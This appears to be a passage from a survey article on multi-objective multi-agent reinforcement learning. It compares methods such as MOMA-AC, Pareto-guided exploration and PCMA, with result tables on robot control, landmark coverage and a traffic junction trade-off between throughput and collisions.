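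Giving every router the same multiplier, computed from the team's total, avoids dividing the budget in advance. Each router still needs an estimate of its own effect on the total, so the credit problem remains. A hard stop can also let a team exceed its budget. In Silva's system, the program checks the remaining budget before the agents act, so five agents can all use the last restoration at once, which may explain some of ACD³-GAT's violations.

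### One set of agents for many weights

Operators who often change their priorities may prefer agents that accept new weights without retraining. *MOMA-AC* (Callaghan, Mason and Mannion, 2025) trains one neural network to do this. At the start of each training episode, all the agents and their shared critic receive the same randomly drawn weights. The critic predicts a separate return for each objective. After training, the operator can enter any weights, and each agent chooses its actions using only those weights and its own observations.

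The tests used simulated robots whose joints were divided among the agents. In two of the three tasks the objectives were speed and low effort, and in the third, Hopper, they were speed and height. The table shows the average weighted score over 50 sets of weights, from ten training runs.

| Task | MOMA-AC | Separate training for each set of weights | Agents trained independently |
|---|---|---|---|
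| HalfCheetah, 2 agents | 1,967 | 887 | 1,095 |
| HalfCheetah, 6 agents | 1,638 | 1,162 | 576 |
| Hopper, 3 agents | 447 | 158 | 102 |
| Walker, 2 agents | 446 | 149 | 196 |

These figures are for the version with two critics, which uses the lower of their two predicted scores. A version with one critic did better on Hopper (767) but reached only 108 on HalfCheetah with six agents. Callaghan and colleagues found that the single critic tended to overestimate future scores.

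MOMA-AC still uses weighted sums, so it can't reliably find policies in non-convex parts of the Pareto front. Behaviour can still change abruptly at a switch point, so it would help to show the operator the expected throughput and incidents next to each setting.

In *Pareto-Guided Exploration for Multi-Objective Multiagent Learning*, Dixit and Tumer (2026) train agents under several sets of weights and archive any agent from a team that no other team dominates, even if that agent scores poorly under every set of weights. In a gathering task where the best resource needed several agents at once, their method's hypervolume was 0.63, versus 0.51 for a MAPPO method that used weighted sums alone. An older method that also selects teams by dominance reached 0.61, so most of the gain may come from selecting by dominance.

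### Different preferences for different agents

All the agents in MOMA-AC receive the same weights, but a team may do better if its members have different ones. In the three-router network, exactly two routers should use the risky link, and routers with identical rewards have no easy way to settle which one stays off it. Suppose each router's reward counts only its own traffic and incidents, and subtracts 5 Mbps per incident for two of the routers and 15 for the third. The third router always gets a higher reward from the protected link, so it stays there while the other two use the risky one. This is the best result for the team when incidents are weighted at the operator's true rate of 5 Mbps each.

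*Learning Coordinated Preference for Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduces PCMA, a method that learns different reward weights for different agents. Each agent maximises the team's return plus a weighted sum of its own guiding rewards, such as progress and safety. A planner network sets each agent's weights based on that agent's observations. The planner learns from the team's reward, plus a bonus for giving agents different weights.

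An example in the paper shows why differences between the agents' weights have to suit the agents. Two agents each choose a number, and the team does best when they choose 0.5 and −0.5. One guiding reward pulls both agents towards 1, and the other pulls both towards −1. If the agents use the same weights, the best they can do is 0.25 and −0.25, for a team return of −1.5625. If the first agent puts three quarters of its weight on the pull towards 1, and the second puts three quarters on the pull towards −1, they reach the best return of −1.5. Swapping their weights leaves both at 0 and lowers the return to −1.75, which is worse than using the same weights.

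In tests with three training runs each, PCMA was best or tied for best on most measures. When two agents had to cover two landmarks, it succeeded every time, compared with 80% for MAPPO with equal weights. In a chase with four predators, PCMA succeeded 96% of the time and MAPPO 91%. Results varied widely between runs in some of the other tasks.

The traffic test most closely resembles the trade-off between throughput and risk. Up to ten simulated cars with no built-in collision avoidance crossed a junction without traffic lights. Cars from the north and east had weights of 0.6 for efficiency and 0.4 for safety, and cars from the south and west had the reverse. The comparison method was SAC, a standard algorithm that doesn't adjust preferences.

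| Method | Cars that completed their route | Cars that collided | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 67.9% | 32.1% | 1,674 |
| PCMA, with preferences kept apart | 68.0% | 23.3% | 1,192 |

Collisions fell by about a quarter, but 29% fewer cars got through. The collision rate also varied widely between the three runs. In another setting, without the rule that kept preferences apart, PCMA and SAC performed almost identically. Neither setting used the planner, so the traffic test doesn't show whether learned preferences help.

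PCMA also has hand-set weights, one for the diversity bonus and one for the guiding rewards. In the landmark task, setting the diversity weight to 0.5 instead of 0.1 or 0.2 slowed learning, and setting the guidance weight to 0.5 made learning unstable.
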